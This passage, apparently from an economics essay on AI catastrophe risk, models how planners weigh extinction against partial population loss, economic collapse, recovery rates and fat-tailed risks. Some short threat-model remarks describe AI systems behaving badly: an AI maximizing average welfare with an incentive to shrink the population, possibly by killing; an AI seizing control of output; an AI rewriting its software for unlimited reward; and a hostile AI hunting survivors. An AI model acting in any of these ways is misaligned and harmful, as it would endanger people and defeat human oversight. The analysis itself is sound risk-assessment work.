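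Whether deaths and economic damage are worse when they come together depends on how the model values death. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of losing 20 percent of the population and a 10 percent chance of losing 30 percent of consumption, with γ = 2 and s = 7. If death reduces utility more when people are poorer, as in Martin and Pindyck's model, combining the two losses in a single disaster makes the expected loss of utility 29 percent larger than if they were independent. If the model instead assigns death a fixed utility, combining them makes the expected loss 4 percent smaller, because the people who die don't also suffer the fall in consumption.

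However, a combined disaster may be cheaper to prevent. *Averting Catastrophes* treats threats that the same policy can stop as a single catastrophe. In the example with three disasters, if one policy could avert both B and C for 20 percent of consumption, the score for averting them would rise from 1.41 to 1.76. Similarly, society would pay only once for an AI safety measure that prevents both mass death and economic collapse, so an analysis that counted the cost again for each benefit would undervalue the measure.

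Economic damage can also change how much extinction risk the planner accepts. One example is Jones's planner with γ = 2 and a cutoff of 4.9 percent, who faces a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster that kills a fifth of the population.

| What happens to the survivors | Expected loss from the disaster | Tolerated extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| They keep their consumption and 10% growth | 2.0% | 2.9% |
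| They lose half their consumption but keep 10% growth | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| They keep their consumption but growth falls to 2% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| They lose half their consumption and growth falls to 2% | 3.0% | 1.9% |

With 10 percent growth, survivors who lose half their consumption return to their previous level in about seven years. At 2 percent growth, recovery takes about 35 years, so the same loss does several times as much harm.

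## Should the loss of part of the population be counted per head or in total?

So far, Jones's planner has added up everyone's wellbeing, which means a disaster that kills a fifth of the population reduces welfare by about a fifth. A planner could instead use the average wellbeing of the people alive, much as economists judge countries by income per person. If the survivors live as well as before, the average doesn't change, so the disaster counts as no loss under this measure.

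### Why extinction-only models can avoid the question

Growiec and Prettner give a welfare function that covers both approaches. Written with consumption per person, c, welfare in any year is

N^ν × u(c)

where N is the number of people alive and ν, between 0 and 1, is the weight on population size. At ν = 1 this is total welfare, and at ν = 0 it is welfare per head. (Growiec and Prettner put humanity's total consumption inside u, but ν = 0 gives an average only with consumption per person.)

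In an extinction-only model, the planner compares (1 − δ) × N^ν × u(AI) with N^ν × u(no AI). N^ν cancels for any value of ν, just as population size does in Jones's simplest model.

The weight ν matters slightly if the population grows at a rate n, because it lowers the effective discount rate by ν × n. Suppose the population grows by 2 percent a year and a per-head planner discounts at 5 percent. Switching to total welfare lowers the rate to 3 percent, but the cutoff in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case is 0.28 percent at both rates. The choice makes a large difference only if AI changes population growth, as in harsimony's version of Jones's model.

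### Losing half of humanity

If some people survive, N differs between the outcomes, so it no longer cancels. If a share ψ dies and the survivors' consumption stays the same, the share of welfare lost is 1 − (1 − ψ)^ν.

| Share killed | ν = 1 (total) | ν = 0.5 | ν = 0.1 | ν = 0 (per head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 7% | 0 |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
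| All but one person | ~100% | ~100% | 90% | 0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, where ν = 0, one person living well counts for as much as 8 billion people living equally well, so the loss stays at 0 percent until the last person dies and then jumps to 100 percent. Average wellbeing is undefined when nobody is alive, so the 100 percent loss appears only because the modeller separately sets welfare after extinction to zero. Any ν above 0 spreads some of the loss over the earlier deaths.

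The expected-loss rule becomes

δ + q × E[1 − (1 − ψ)^ν] < δ*

When ν = 0, this becomes δ < δ*, the extinction-only rule. An extinction-only model therefore leaves nothing out for a per-head planner, as long as survivors' consumption does not fall.

Jones's planner accepts AI if the extinction risk is at most 4.9 percent. If AI also carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity, the cutoff depends on how the planner counts the lost population. With total welfare (ν = 1), the disaster's expected loss is 5 percent, so the planner rejects AI even if extinction is impossible. With ν = 0.5, the cutoff falls to about 2 percent. With per-head welfare (ν = 0), it stays at 4.9 percent.

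Weights between 0 and 1 also match the common feeling that a 10 percent chance of losing everyone is worse than the certain loss of a tenth of the population. With ν = 0.5, the expected loss is 10 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second. But the formula does this by making the smaller disaster less bad, not by making extinction worse, so it raises the amount of risk the planner tolerates. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths would want an adjustment that lowers that amount.

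### Do survivors get richer?

A disaster that killed people but left machines and buildings intact would leave more capital for each survivor. In the standard production function with a capital share of one third, output per head rises with the cube root of capital per head. If such a disaster killed half the population, capital per head would double and output per head would rise by 26 percent.

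That gain wouldn't last, because with twice as much capital per person, wear and tear would outpace new saving. If 6 percent of capital wears out each year, the population stays at its new size and people save the same share of income as before, half the gain disappears in about 19 years. If the disaster destroys half the capital along with half the people, output per head doesn't change, as the table above assumes.

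AI could make the survivors' gain much larger. In Growiec and Prettner's model of a fully automated economy, output depends on capital, including computers and robots, and not on the number of people. Half of humanity could die without reducing output, and each survivor could then consume twice as much.

If half the population dies and the survivors' consumption doubles, welfare per head rises by 8 percent, from 6 to 6.5, under Jones's utility function for γ = 2 (7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set to 1). Total welfare falls by 46 percent, from 6 to 0.5 × 6.5 = 3.25 per original person.

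| Survivors' consumption after half the population dies | ν = 1 | ν = 0.5 | ν = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% loss | 29% loss | No change |
| Up 26% | 48% loss | 27% loss | 3% gain |
| Doubled | 46% loss | 23% loss | 8% gain |

Survivors' gains barely matter to a planner who adds up welfare, because people at today's American living standards are already close to the ceiling on utility. A planner would see mass death as an improvement only if they held something very close to the pure per-head view (ν = 0). If survivors' consumption doubles, ν has to be below about 0.12. Even if survivors became infinitely rich, ν would have to be below 0.22.

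The problem is serious at ν = 0, though. Growiec and Prettner warn that a powerful AI instructed to maximize average welfare would have an incentive to keep the population small, which could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing". Full automation makes the incentive stronger, because people then consume output without adding to it.

The doubling also requires the survivors to receive the output. They might not if a few owners keep it, or if the AI has taken control and uses it for something else. People might also shut the systems down after an AI disaster, and an economy that relied on them could then produce much less per person than before. The most favorable case for survivors is probably one where someone misuses AI to start a pandemic but the automated economy keeps running.

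### Fewer people, fewer ideas

A smaller population also has fewer researchers. In models where growth comes from new ideas, this makes living standards rise more slowly for everyone. Jones notes that, in a standard model of this kind, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent a year would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast.

Suppose growth is initially proportional to the number of researchers, and half of them die. Growth falls from 2 to 1 percent a year, and the survivors lose their 26 percent gain within about 23 years, even if their extra capital never wears out. After that, they are poorer than they would have been without the disaster, so it is a loss even for a planner who counts per head.

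Automated research would remove this effect. Growiec and Prettner report that growth stops depending on human work once AI fully automates either production or research. With partial automation, people still do the tasks that limit growth. A disaster that struck while AI was dangerous but still needed human researchers would therefore leave survivors worse off than one that killed as many people after full automation, as long as the automated systems kept running.

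### What happened after plague and AIDS

The Black Death is the best-known case of survivors getting richer. Voigtländer and Voth (2013) estimate in *The Three Horsemen of Riches* that it killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. English wages roughly doubled afterwards and then fell back somewhat. British output per head rose by about a third and stayed at that level until the Industrial Revolution. The cube-root formula predicts a rise of only 14 to 26 percent for that death toll, but medieval farming also depended on land, which the plague left untouched.

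In a farming economy, higher wages normally let more children survive, and the population grows until wages fall back to where they started. Voigtländer and Voth argue that Europe's gain lasted because higher incomes kept the death rate high. Richer Europeans bought more goods made in cities, where deaths far exceeded births. Rulers collected more tax and spent it on wars, and armies and traders spread disease. China also suffered from plague, but its cities were healthier and it was politically united, so Voigtländer and Voth think any gains there were temporary. Europe's high income per head thus came with a permanently higher death rate, which a planner who adds up welfare would count as a further loss.

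Voigtländer and Voth doubt that the same thing would happen today, because modern economies depend on skills that are lost when people die. The studies they cite have mixed results. One found that the US states hit hardest by the 1918 flu grew faster afterwards, while another found that high mortality in Africa, including from AIDS, discourages investment and slows growth.

The sharpest dispute is over AIDS. *The gift of the dying* (Young, 2005) simulates South Africa's economy with and without the epidemic. Orphaned children get less education, which lowers later incomes. But Young estimates that HIV also sharply reduces births, both because people avoid unprotected sex and because scarce labor makes women's time more valuable. In the simulation, fewer people share the capital, so income per person stays higher than it would have been without the epidemic.

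Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan (2010), in *HIV and Fertility Revisited*, trace Young's estimated fall in births to missing data. South Africa had no figures on HIV rates before 1990, so Young set the rates to zero, which affects 66 percent of the observations. His estimate implies that if everyone were infected, fertility would be 80 percent lower. When Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan use only the years with real data, the effect reverses, and universal infection would make fertility about five times as high. In their simulation, income per person is then lower than it would be without HIV.

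A fivefold increase is hard to believe too, and the effect is zero if the data start in 1986. Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan draw no general conclusion from their estimate. Better evidence comes from surveys that tested women for HIV. *HIV and Fertility in Africa* (Juhn, Kalemli-Ozcan and Turan 2008) finds that infected women have fewer children, but that the local infection rate has no significant effect on how many children uninfected women have. Young's large fall in births therefore looks like an artifact, and most of the case that AIDS made later generations richer depends on it.

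Even if Young were right about incomes, the simulation wouldn't show that the epidemic was good on balance. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2024), in *Population and Welfare*, point out that Young doesn't put a value on the deaths themselves. Young does discuss using the survivors' higher incomes to pay for drugs that would prevent deaths.

### Deaths and missing births

Adhami and colleagues measure how much the choice between total and per-head welfare affects ordinary economic statistics. Across 101 countries, consumption per person grew by 2.1 percent a year between 1960 and 2019. Adding the value of population growth, converted into the same units, raises the figure to 6.2 percent. On average, a 1 percent larger population is worth as much as 2.7 percent more consumption for everyone, and in the United States it is worth about 5 percent more. Consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan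 and threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by 30 percent, so total welfare grew more in Mexico.

Adhami and colleagues set out the main argument for the total view, though they don't claim that the view is correct. The argument starts from three principles: making some people better off and nobody worse off is an improvement, inequality isn't good in itself, and adding someone with a life worth living doesn't make the world worse. Together with some technical conditions, these principles imply ν = 1.

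Any lower weight breaks the third principle. Suppose ν = 0.5 and the population grows by 10 percent, with the added people's lives barely worth living and everyone else's unchanged. Average wellbeing falls by 9 percent but the population term rises by only 5 percent, so welfare falls even though nobody is harmed.

The standard objection to the total view is the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population of people with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happy one. Twenty-nine philosophers and economists have jointly argued that this isn't a good enough reason to reject the view. The objection is also not very relevant to catastrophes, which end lives that are mostly well worth living.

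The average view has stranger implications. It can favor removing people who are happy but less happy than average. It can also favor adding a few people whose lives are full of suffering over adding many whose lives are slightly good, because the larger group might lower the average more.

Growiec and Prettner's per-head case averages over the people alive at each date, so anyone who dies drops out of the calculation. A planner could instead average lifetime utility over everyone, including those who die. Suppose everyone is halfway through an eighty-year life with a constant utility of 6 per year, and half of them die. Those who die get 240 units of lifetime utility instead of 480, so the group's average falls to 360, a loss of 25 percent. If the survivors' consumption doubles for the rest of their lives, the loss is still 23 percent. The per-head case treats mass death as no loss because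 it leaves the dead out of the average, which a planner who cares about averages doesn't have to do.

Under critical-level utilitarianism, a new life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. If a modeller subtracts a level of 3 from everyone's utility in every year, someone at today's utility of 6 counts as 3. Even in an extinction-only model, this raises Jones's cutoff to 8.7 percent, just as halving the value of a year of life would. But the usual version of the view subtracts the level only once per life, when a person comes into existence. Killing someone already alive doesn't undo that subtraction, so the death counts as a loss of all the wellbeing they would still have had, and only a missing birth counts for less.

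Many people would go further and say that a missing birth isn't a loss at all. *The welfare economics of population* (Broome, 1996) starts from this intuition, that creating people is morally neutral, and examines whether average, critical-level and other theories can accommodate it. An example with one possible person shows the difficulty. If a world where she has a decent life and a world where she has a wonderful life are each exactly as good as a world without her, then the two lives must be equally good, which they obviously aren't.

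Economists often treat deaths and births differently. Martin and Pindyck, for example, count deaths in a catastrophe as bad but don't value extra births. For a planner who counts only people already alive, the death of half of them is half as bad as the death of all of them. The expected-loss rule with ψ then holds for people alive today, and later births can't make up for the deaths.

A value of ν below 1 is therefore easier to defend for people who are never born than for people who are killed. A single exponent can't make that distinction, because N^ν is the same whether the population is small because of a massacre or because parents chose to have fewer children. For a catastrophe, it would be better to count the deaths in full and give missing births a separate weight, anywhere from zero to the full value of a life.

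## How much worse is extinction than a collapse people recover from?

Extinction prevents every later birth, which is why some philosophers think it far worse than a disaster with even a few survivors. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater, because the first war already kills almost everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so the surviving 1 percent could have almost all of human history ahead of them.

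### How people judge the last deaths

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested what most people think. They lowered the smaller death toll from 99 to 80 percent, to make recovery more plausible, and didn't say what caused the catastrophe. Participants first ranked three outcomes, in which no catastrophe happens, 80 percent of people die, or everyone dies. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last were then asked whether the difference between the first and second outcomes was greater than the difference between the second and third.

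| Version of the question | British participants who chose the second difference | American participants who chose the second difference |
|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors recover and humanity reaches a utopia | 77% | 67% |

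Each participant saw only one version. All the increases over the basic description are statistically significant except the American result for sterility. Schubert and colleagues also surveyed people who considered existential risk the world's most important problem, and 24 of the 28 who answered the basic version chose the second difference.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. That probably explains much of the result, since a short reminder doubled the British figure. But the basic description leaves out whether the survivors recover. Someone who expects them never to rebuild has good reason to think that losing 80 percent of people does most of the harm that extinction would.

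### What recovery is worth

Suppose a catastrophe kills a share ψ of the population, and the gap between the actual population and the one there would otherwise have been then closes at a rate r. After t years, the gap is ψe^(−rt). If wellbeing per person is constant and the planner discounts at a rate ρ, the share of all future welfare lost is

ρ × ∫ ψe^(−rt) × e^(−ρt) dt = ψρ / (ρ + r)

where the integral runs from today onward. With no recovery, r is zero and the loss is ψ, as in the expected-loss rule.

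If a catastrophe kills half of humanity and r = 1 percent, half the gap closes in 69 years. At ρ = 2 percent, the effective rate in Jones's model, the catastrophe destroys a third of welfare, so extinction is 3 times as bad. At ρ = 0.1 percent, the catastrophe destroys 4.5 percent of welfare, so extinction is 22 times as bad.

The expected-loss rule becomes δ + q × E[ψ] × ρ/(ρ + r) < δ*. The next table shows the highest probability of each catastrophe that Jones's planner would accept if that catastrophe were the only risk, assuming γ = 2 and 10 percent growth.

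| Effective discount rate | Extinction | Half die, no recovery | Half die, gap closes at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 12% |

The more patient planner is nine times as strict about extinction but only slightly stricter about the disaster with recovery. This is because faster growth brings only a temporary benefit when utility has a ceiling, since AI gets people close to the ceiling sooner but they would have got there anyway. A patient planner won't risk extinction for a temporary benefit, but may well risk a disaster that people recover from.

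At a 2 percent discount rate, the catastrophe in the experiment, which kills 80 percent of people, destroys 53 percent of welfare. So the majority's answer to the basic question is correct for Jones's planner, even though people recover. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the catastrophe destroys only 7 percent, and Parfit's answer is correct.

The formula understates the harm of Parfit's 99 percent war, though. Closing half of that gap in 69 years would take population growth of almost 6 percent a year. If the population instead grew 1 percent a year faster than it would have without the war, it would take about 460 years to catch up. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the war would destroy 30 percent of welfare, so extinction would be about 3 times as bad as the war, rather than 11 times. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the war would destroy 98 percent of welfare, almost as much as extinction.

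How much worse extinction is also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that many estimates of the value of preventing extinction are too high because they ignore background risk, the chance that something else ends humanity later. In the formula, a constant background risk adds to the discount rate, ρ. If humanity faced a one in six chance of extinction every century from other causes, ρ would rise from 0.1 to about 0.28 percent. Extinction would then be 9 times as bad as losing half of humanity, instead of 22 times.

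### Does the population return to its old path?

Alexandrie and Eden examine whether economists' models of fertility predict that survivors of a catastrophe would have enough extra children for the population to recover. They compare catastrophes by a long-term value ratio, the share of all future lives lost divided by the share of current lives lost. The ratio is 1 for extinction. It is also 1 for a smaller catastrophe if the population stays smaller by the same proportion forever, but it is below 1 if the population recovers.

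An assumption about governments is what makes the ratio a measure of how much good an extra dollar does. Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments care only about people alive today and divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of current lives. The last dollar spent on preventing a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of the population must then lower its probability ten times as much as the last dollar spent on preventing extinction lowers the probability of extinction. If the population never recovers from the smaller catastrophe, the two dollars also save the same number of future lives. If it does recover, the dollar spent on preventing extinction saves more of them.

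Governments may not divide their money so well. If they spend too little on preventing extinction, as Chevalier's figures for asteroid defense suggest, an extra dollar there does more good than the ratio implies.

Alexandrie and Eden look first at a disaster that kills people but leaves machines, buildings and land intact:

- In the **Malthusian model**, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more resources each, become richer and have more children until the population reaches its old limit. The ratio is below 1.
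- In the **social determinants model**, people have as many children as their culture considers normal. A population that falls by half stays half as large as it would have been. The ratio is 1.
- In the **Barro-Becker model**, parents value both children and consumption. Higher wealth lets survivors afford more children, but higher wages also make time spent raising them more expensive. The ratio can be above or below 1.

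In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration of the Barro-Becker model, the population partly recovers if a disaster kills less than about 13 percent of people. After larger disasters, the effect of higher wages is stronger, and the population ends up even further below its old path than it was just after the disaster. The ratio of the long-run loss to the initial loss peaks at just under 2.4 for a disaster that kills about 35 percent of people, so the long-run population is more than 80 percent smaller than it would have been. A very patient planner would consider this disaster almost as bad as extinction. But Alexandrie and Eden say the calibration shows only that such amplification is possible.

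Their argument is stronger for disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the capital, wages don't change, so people have no economic reason to have more or fewer children, and the population stays half as large. In a summary of the work, Alexandrie notes that the Malthusian model gives this result only if natural resources shrink in the same proportion. In that model, the population could still recover from a war that left farmland usable.

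The Malthusian model fits modern families poorly, because fertility has fallen as people have become richer. It could become relevant again if AI and robots expanded until energy or land ran short. Full automation might also help the population recover in the Barro-Becker model. If people no longer worked for wages, a labor shortage wouldn't make raising children more expensive, and survivors who owned a share of the machines would be richer.

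Alexandrie and Eden describe how a donor could buy lasting population gains by combining malaria nets, which save a life for about $5,000, with $40,000 of capital for the person saved. If the population stays larger by the same proportion forever, and 10^24 people would otherwise live in the future, $100 adds 275 billion future lives. That is about 1,000 times the estimate they cite for spending on biosecurity. They warn against taking the figure literally. It requires today's fertility patterns to hold for as long as humanity exists, and small differences in population seem unlikely to last that long.

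Alexandrie and Eden published the final version in August 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. A commentary with nearly the same title, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, objects that spending can't target only one severity. For example, preparing for pandemics makes mild, catastrophic and extinction-level ones all less likely. The commentary concludes that this narrows the differences between projects but doesn't show which is best.

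The same is true of AI safety measures that lower every probability in a severity distribution. In the spread-out hazard from the first table, extinction accounts for a fifth of expected deaths. If the gap closes at 1 percent a year, extinction accounts for 27 percent of the expected welfare loss at a 2 percent discount rate and 73 percent at 0.1 percent. A patient planner would therefore value a general safety measure mostly for preventing extinction, even though most of the deaths it prevented in the short run would be from smaller disasters.

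### Could survivors rebuild?

These fertility models assume that the economy keeps working. After a deeper collapse, survivors might lose industrial food production, clean water and electricity for years. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez considers three disasters, with more physical damage in the deadlier ones. She thinks extinction within a generation is "exceedingly unlikely" if 50 percent of people die, "very unlikely" if 90 percent die and "fairly unlikely" if 99.99 percent die, which leaves 800,000 survivors. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

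Rodriguez's main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99 percent chance for each, the chance that every group dies out rises to 45 percent.

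She also considers evidence that survival is harder than it looks. More than 100 explorers on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. But perhaps 1 to 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and leftover supplies would give others time to learn how.

The calculation works much better for an AI accident than for a hostile AI that is still running. A drought in one region doesn't make a drought elsewhere much more likely, but a hostile AI could hunt down every group of survivors. The fates of the groups would then depend on each other, and the chance of extinction could be almost as high as the chance that a given group dies out.

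Past recoveries are encouraging but don't closely match a global collapse. A video script by A Happier World, based on a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill, says that Europe's population took about two centuries to recover from the Black Death. Closing nine-tenths of a gap in that time corresponds to r of about 1.2 percent, close to the rate used above. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, but it could draw on help from the rest of Japan. The city of Rome took about 1,400 years to exceed its ancient peak. No known disaster has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population, so there is no precedent for recovering from the larger losses that matter most here.

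Guesses at how long it would take to rebuild an industrial society from hunting and gathering range from about a century to tens of thousands of years. Optimists point out that survivors would have books, scrap metal and working machines to copy, and would know what was possible. But earlier generations have used much of the easy-to-reach coal. A Happier World warns that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialize if the rest of that coal were gone too.

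The range of severities matters much more to a patient planner than to an impatient one. Suppose a collapse reduces welfare to zero until a sudden, full recovery. At a 2 percent discount rate, a 200-year collapse is 98 percent as bad as extinction, so a longer one can't be much worse. At 0.1 percent, a 200-year collapse is 18 percent as bad, and a 1,000-year collapse is 63 percent as bad.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for the book *How Worlds Collapse*, summarized its conclusion in a comment on the video. He thinks that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though possible. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, because they could be much worse than today's. The recovery formula leaves this out, since it counts people and assumes that their lives eventually become as good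 as they would have been without the collapse.

An economy that depends on AI could recover very differently. Growiec and Prettner describe a fully automated world in which the AI suddenly stops working, for example because it has changed its own software to receive unlimited reward without doing anything. By then, robot-run factories would have replaced the machines that people know how to use, and nobody would understand the technology well enough to maintain it. Survivors might also fight over what was left. Growiec and Prettner don't estimate how likely this is or how long recovery would take.

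Most of Rodriguez's reasons for optimism would be weaker in that world. There might be few farmers left, and useful books might be decades out of date. Suppose, for example, that the AI stops after 50 years and welfare is then zero for 200 years. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, Jones's planner would accept about a 13 percent chance of this at a discount rate of 2 percent, but only about a 3 percent chance at a rate of 0.1 percent.

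If the AI still worked after a disaster, or people could restart it safely, rebuilding could be faster than any in history. At 30 percent growth, an economy that lost half its output would regain it in a little over two years. The population would take much longer to recover, because AI can't replace lost people as quickly as lost factories.

### Are many deaths at once worse than the same deaths apart?

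In the calculations so far, losing half of all welfare is half as bad as losing all of it. A planner might instead give extra weight to deaths that happen together. Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary reason people might do this, which they take from the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson.

Suppose each member of a population has a 10 percent chance of dying before having children. If these risks are independent, a tenth of the population dies in each generation. If each generation instead has a 20 percent chance of a disaster that kills half of everyone, each person's risk is still 10 percent, but over many generations the population shrinks as if about 13 percent died each time, because the losses multiply. If each generation has a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, the population is certain to disappear eventually. Natural selection should therefore favor people who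 fear shared risks more than individual ones.

*The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds* (Robson and Samuelson, 2022) finds that this aversion has no upper limit in a model where people need a minimum level of consumption to have children. But the fears people evolved to have don't determine what a planner should value.

Evolution may also have made people less patient. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) finds that shared risks to survival lead people to discount the future faster than individual risks do. Faster discounting reduces how much worse extinction is than a collapse people recover from.

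Growiec and Prettner argue that any extra aversion to extinction would simply add to the discount rate, and that they already test a range of rates. This argument works for a danger that continues over time, but not for a single, immediate risk. With γ = 1.5 and 30 percent growth, raising the discount rate from 1 to 3 percent increases the immediate extinction risk their planner accepts from 0.22 to 0.28 percent, whereas greater aversion to extinction should lower it.

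*Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2015) separates aversion to catastrophe from impatience. The standard planner adds up discounted utility and is neutral about risks to the total. The alternative planner is averse to such risks but doesn't discount the future just because it is later. Both planners can behave identically in an economy without pollution, so we can't tell from ordinary saving and interest rates which one better describes society. But once pollution makes a climate collapse more likely, the alternative planner wants much stricter policy. According to the 2013 version of the paper, switching from the standard planner to the alternative has about the same effect as multiplying the collapse risk by 100.

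The multiple of 100 is specific to that climate model, but a simpler calculation shows how aversion to risks to total welfare could affect decisions about AI. Let x be the share of welfare that remains, which is 1 if AI goes well and 0 if humanity goes extinct. The planner maximizes the average of 1 − e^(−2x) instead of the average of x, so a small amount of extra welfare is worth about seven times as much near extinction as when AI goes well. The table keeps Jones's effective discount rate of 2 percent, with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth.

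| | Neutral about risks to total welfare | Averse to risks to total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated extinction risk | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Tolerated risk of permanently losing half of humanity | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Extinction compared with that loss | 2 times as bad | 3.7 times as bad |

Such aversion makes the planner stricter about both kinds of catastrophe, especially extinction. Lowering the population weight ν, by contrast, leaves the extinction cutoff at 4.9 percent.

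Both hazards in the first table kill 1 percent of people on average, but for the averse planner the spread-out hazard is only about half as bad as the all-or-nothing one, even if the population never recovers. If this planner learned that some of the probability assigned to extinction belonged to smaller disasters, they would become more willing to adopt AI, and by more than the fall in expected deaths alone would justify.

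## What happens when the worst outcomes have fat tails?

A planner who gives extra weight to the largest losses needs to know how likely those losses are, but there is very little data on that. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that this ignorance alone can make the value of avoiding a catastrophe unlimited. He focused on climate change but listed "runaway computer systems" among the other threats to which the argument might apply.

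### How ignorance makes a tail fat

Weitzman's model has two periods, today and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, and people have CRRA utility with risk aversion γ. Weitzman asks how much consumption people today would give up to guarantee one more unit in the future. Without discounting, this amount is the average over possible futures of C^(−γ), the utility that the extra unit would add. The poorest futures count most in this average because, with γ = 2, an extra unit adds 100 times as much utility when C is 0.1 as when it is 1.

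Suppose first that the logarithm of C has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation σ. The value of the guaranteed unit is then

E[C^(−γ)] = exp(−γμ + ½γ²σ²)

With γ = 2 and μ = 0, this is 7.4 when σ = 1 and about 3,000 when σ = 2. It rises very fast with σ but is always finite.

In practice, people have to estimate σ, the scale parameter that sets how widely outcomes spread. Weitzman supposes that they have n past observations and begin with prior weights proportional to σ^(−k), where a higher k means stronger prior knowledge that σ is small. After seeing the data, the probability they give to very large values of σ is proportional to σ^(−(n+k)). If n + k = 10, a σ of 4 is about 1,000 times less likely than a σ of 2, but it makes the guaranteed unit 26 billion times more valuable. More data makes large values of σ less likely, but the unit's average value over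 all possible values of σ is still infinite for any finite n and k.

Averaging over normal distributions with different σ gives a Student's t-distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has fat tails. An outcome six standard deviations below the mean has a probability of about 1 in a billion under a normal distribution, but about 1 in 15,000 under a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom.

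We can't infer much about a distribution's tail from its middle. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) fits two curves to estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Both give a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. But the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4 percent under the fat-tailed curve and less than 1 in a million under the thin-tailed one, and evidence about ordinary warming can't show which curve is right.

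### The dismal theorem

An infinite value would mean that no sacrifice was too large, so Weitzman puts a floor, D, under consumption. He treats D as a starvation level at which people die, and sets the utility of death to zero. To choose D, he asks how much extra consumption a person would need to accept a small risk of death. Dividing that amount by the risk gives λ, which he calls a "VSL-like parameter" because it works like the value of a statistical life. The floor is then

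D(λ) = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

The more people value survival, the lower the floor. The formula for the floor is the same as Martin and Pindyck's formula for the death-equivalent fall in consumption, with λ in place of their s.

Let M be the value of the guaranteed unit in a given future. It equals C^(−γ) if consumption is above the floor and D(λ)^(−γ) if it is at or below the floor. For any n and k, the dismal theorem is

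E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞

However much people have learned from the past, a low enough floor makes the value of insurance arbitrarily large. But for any fixed floor, enough data brings that value close to its true level. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is therefore safe when people know a lot compared with how much they stand to lose.

Estimates of λ differ widely. Weitzman takes the value of a life as roughly 100 times yearly consumption, which puts the floor at 1 percent of today's consumption when γ = 2. He thinks λ for a whole civilization would be much higher, and a λ of 1,000 would lower the floor to 0.1 percent. Martin and Pindyck instead compare the value of a life with lifetime consumption, which gives a multiple of 7 and a floor of 12.5 percent. Their comparison fits a permanent fall in consumption better, because the fall and the loss from death then both cover the rest of a person's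 life.

The choice of λ greatly affects willingness to pay. Weitzman calculates that with γ = 2 and λ = 1,000, people would give up about 83 percent of consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With λ = 100, they would give up 33 percent, and with λ = 7, only 3.4 percent. This example has no fat tail, because the catastrophe has one size and a known probability, so the high figure comes entirely from λ.

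### An example where the floor decides the answer

A simpler distribution shows how the tail and the floor interact. Let z = 1 − φ be the share of consumption that survives a disaster, with density βz^(β−1) for z between 0 and 1. The chance that less than z survives is then z^β. With β = 2, the average disaster destroys a third of consumption. A disaster has a 1 percent chance of destroying more than 90 percent and a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying more than 99 percent.

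Under CRRA utility, the harm depends on the average of z^(1−γ), which is

E[z^(1−γ)] = β / (β + 1 − γ)

if β is greater than γ − 1. If β is at or below γ − 1, the average is infinite. With β = 2, it becomes infinite once γ reaches 3.

Counting every outcome below a consumption floor as if it were at the floor makes the average finite again. With γ = 3, the average is 3.7 for a floor of 26 percent, which is Martin and Pindyck's death-equivalent level for that γ, and 10.2 for a floor of 1 percent. The table shows the certain fall in consumption that would be as bad as each average.

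| Floor on consumption | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 43% | 48% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% | 69% | 85% |
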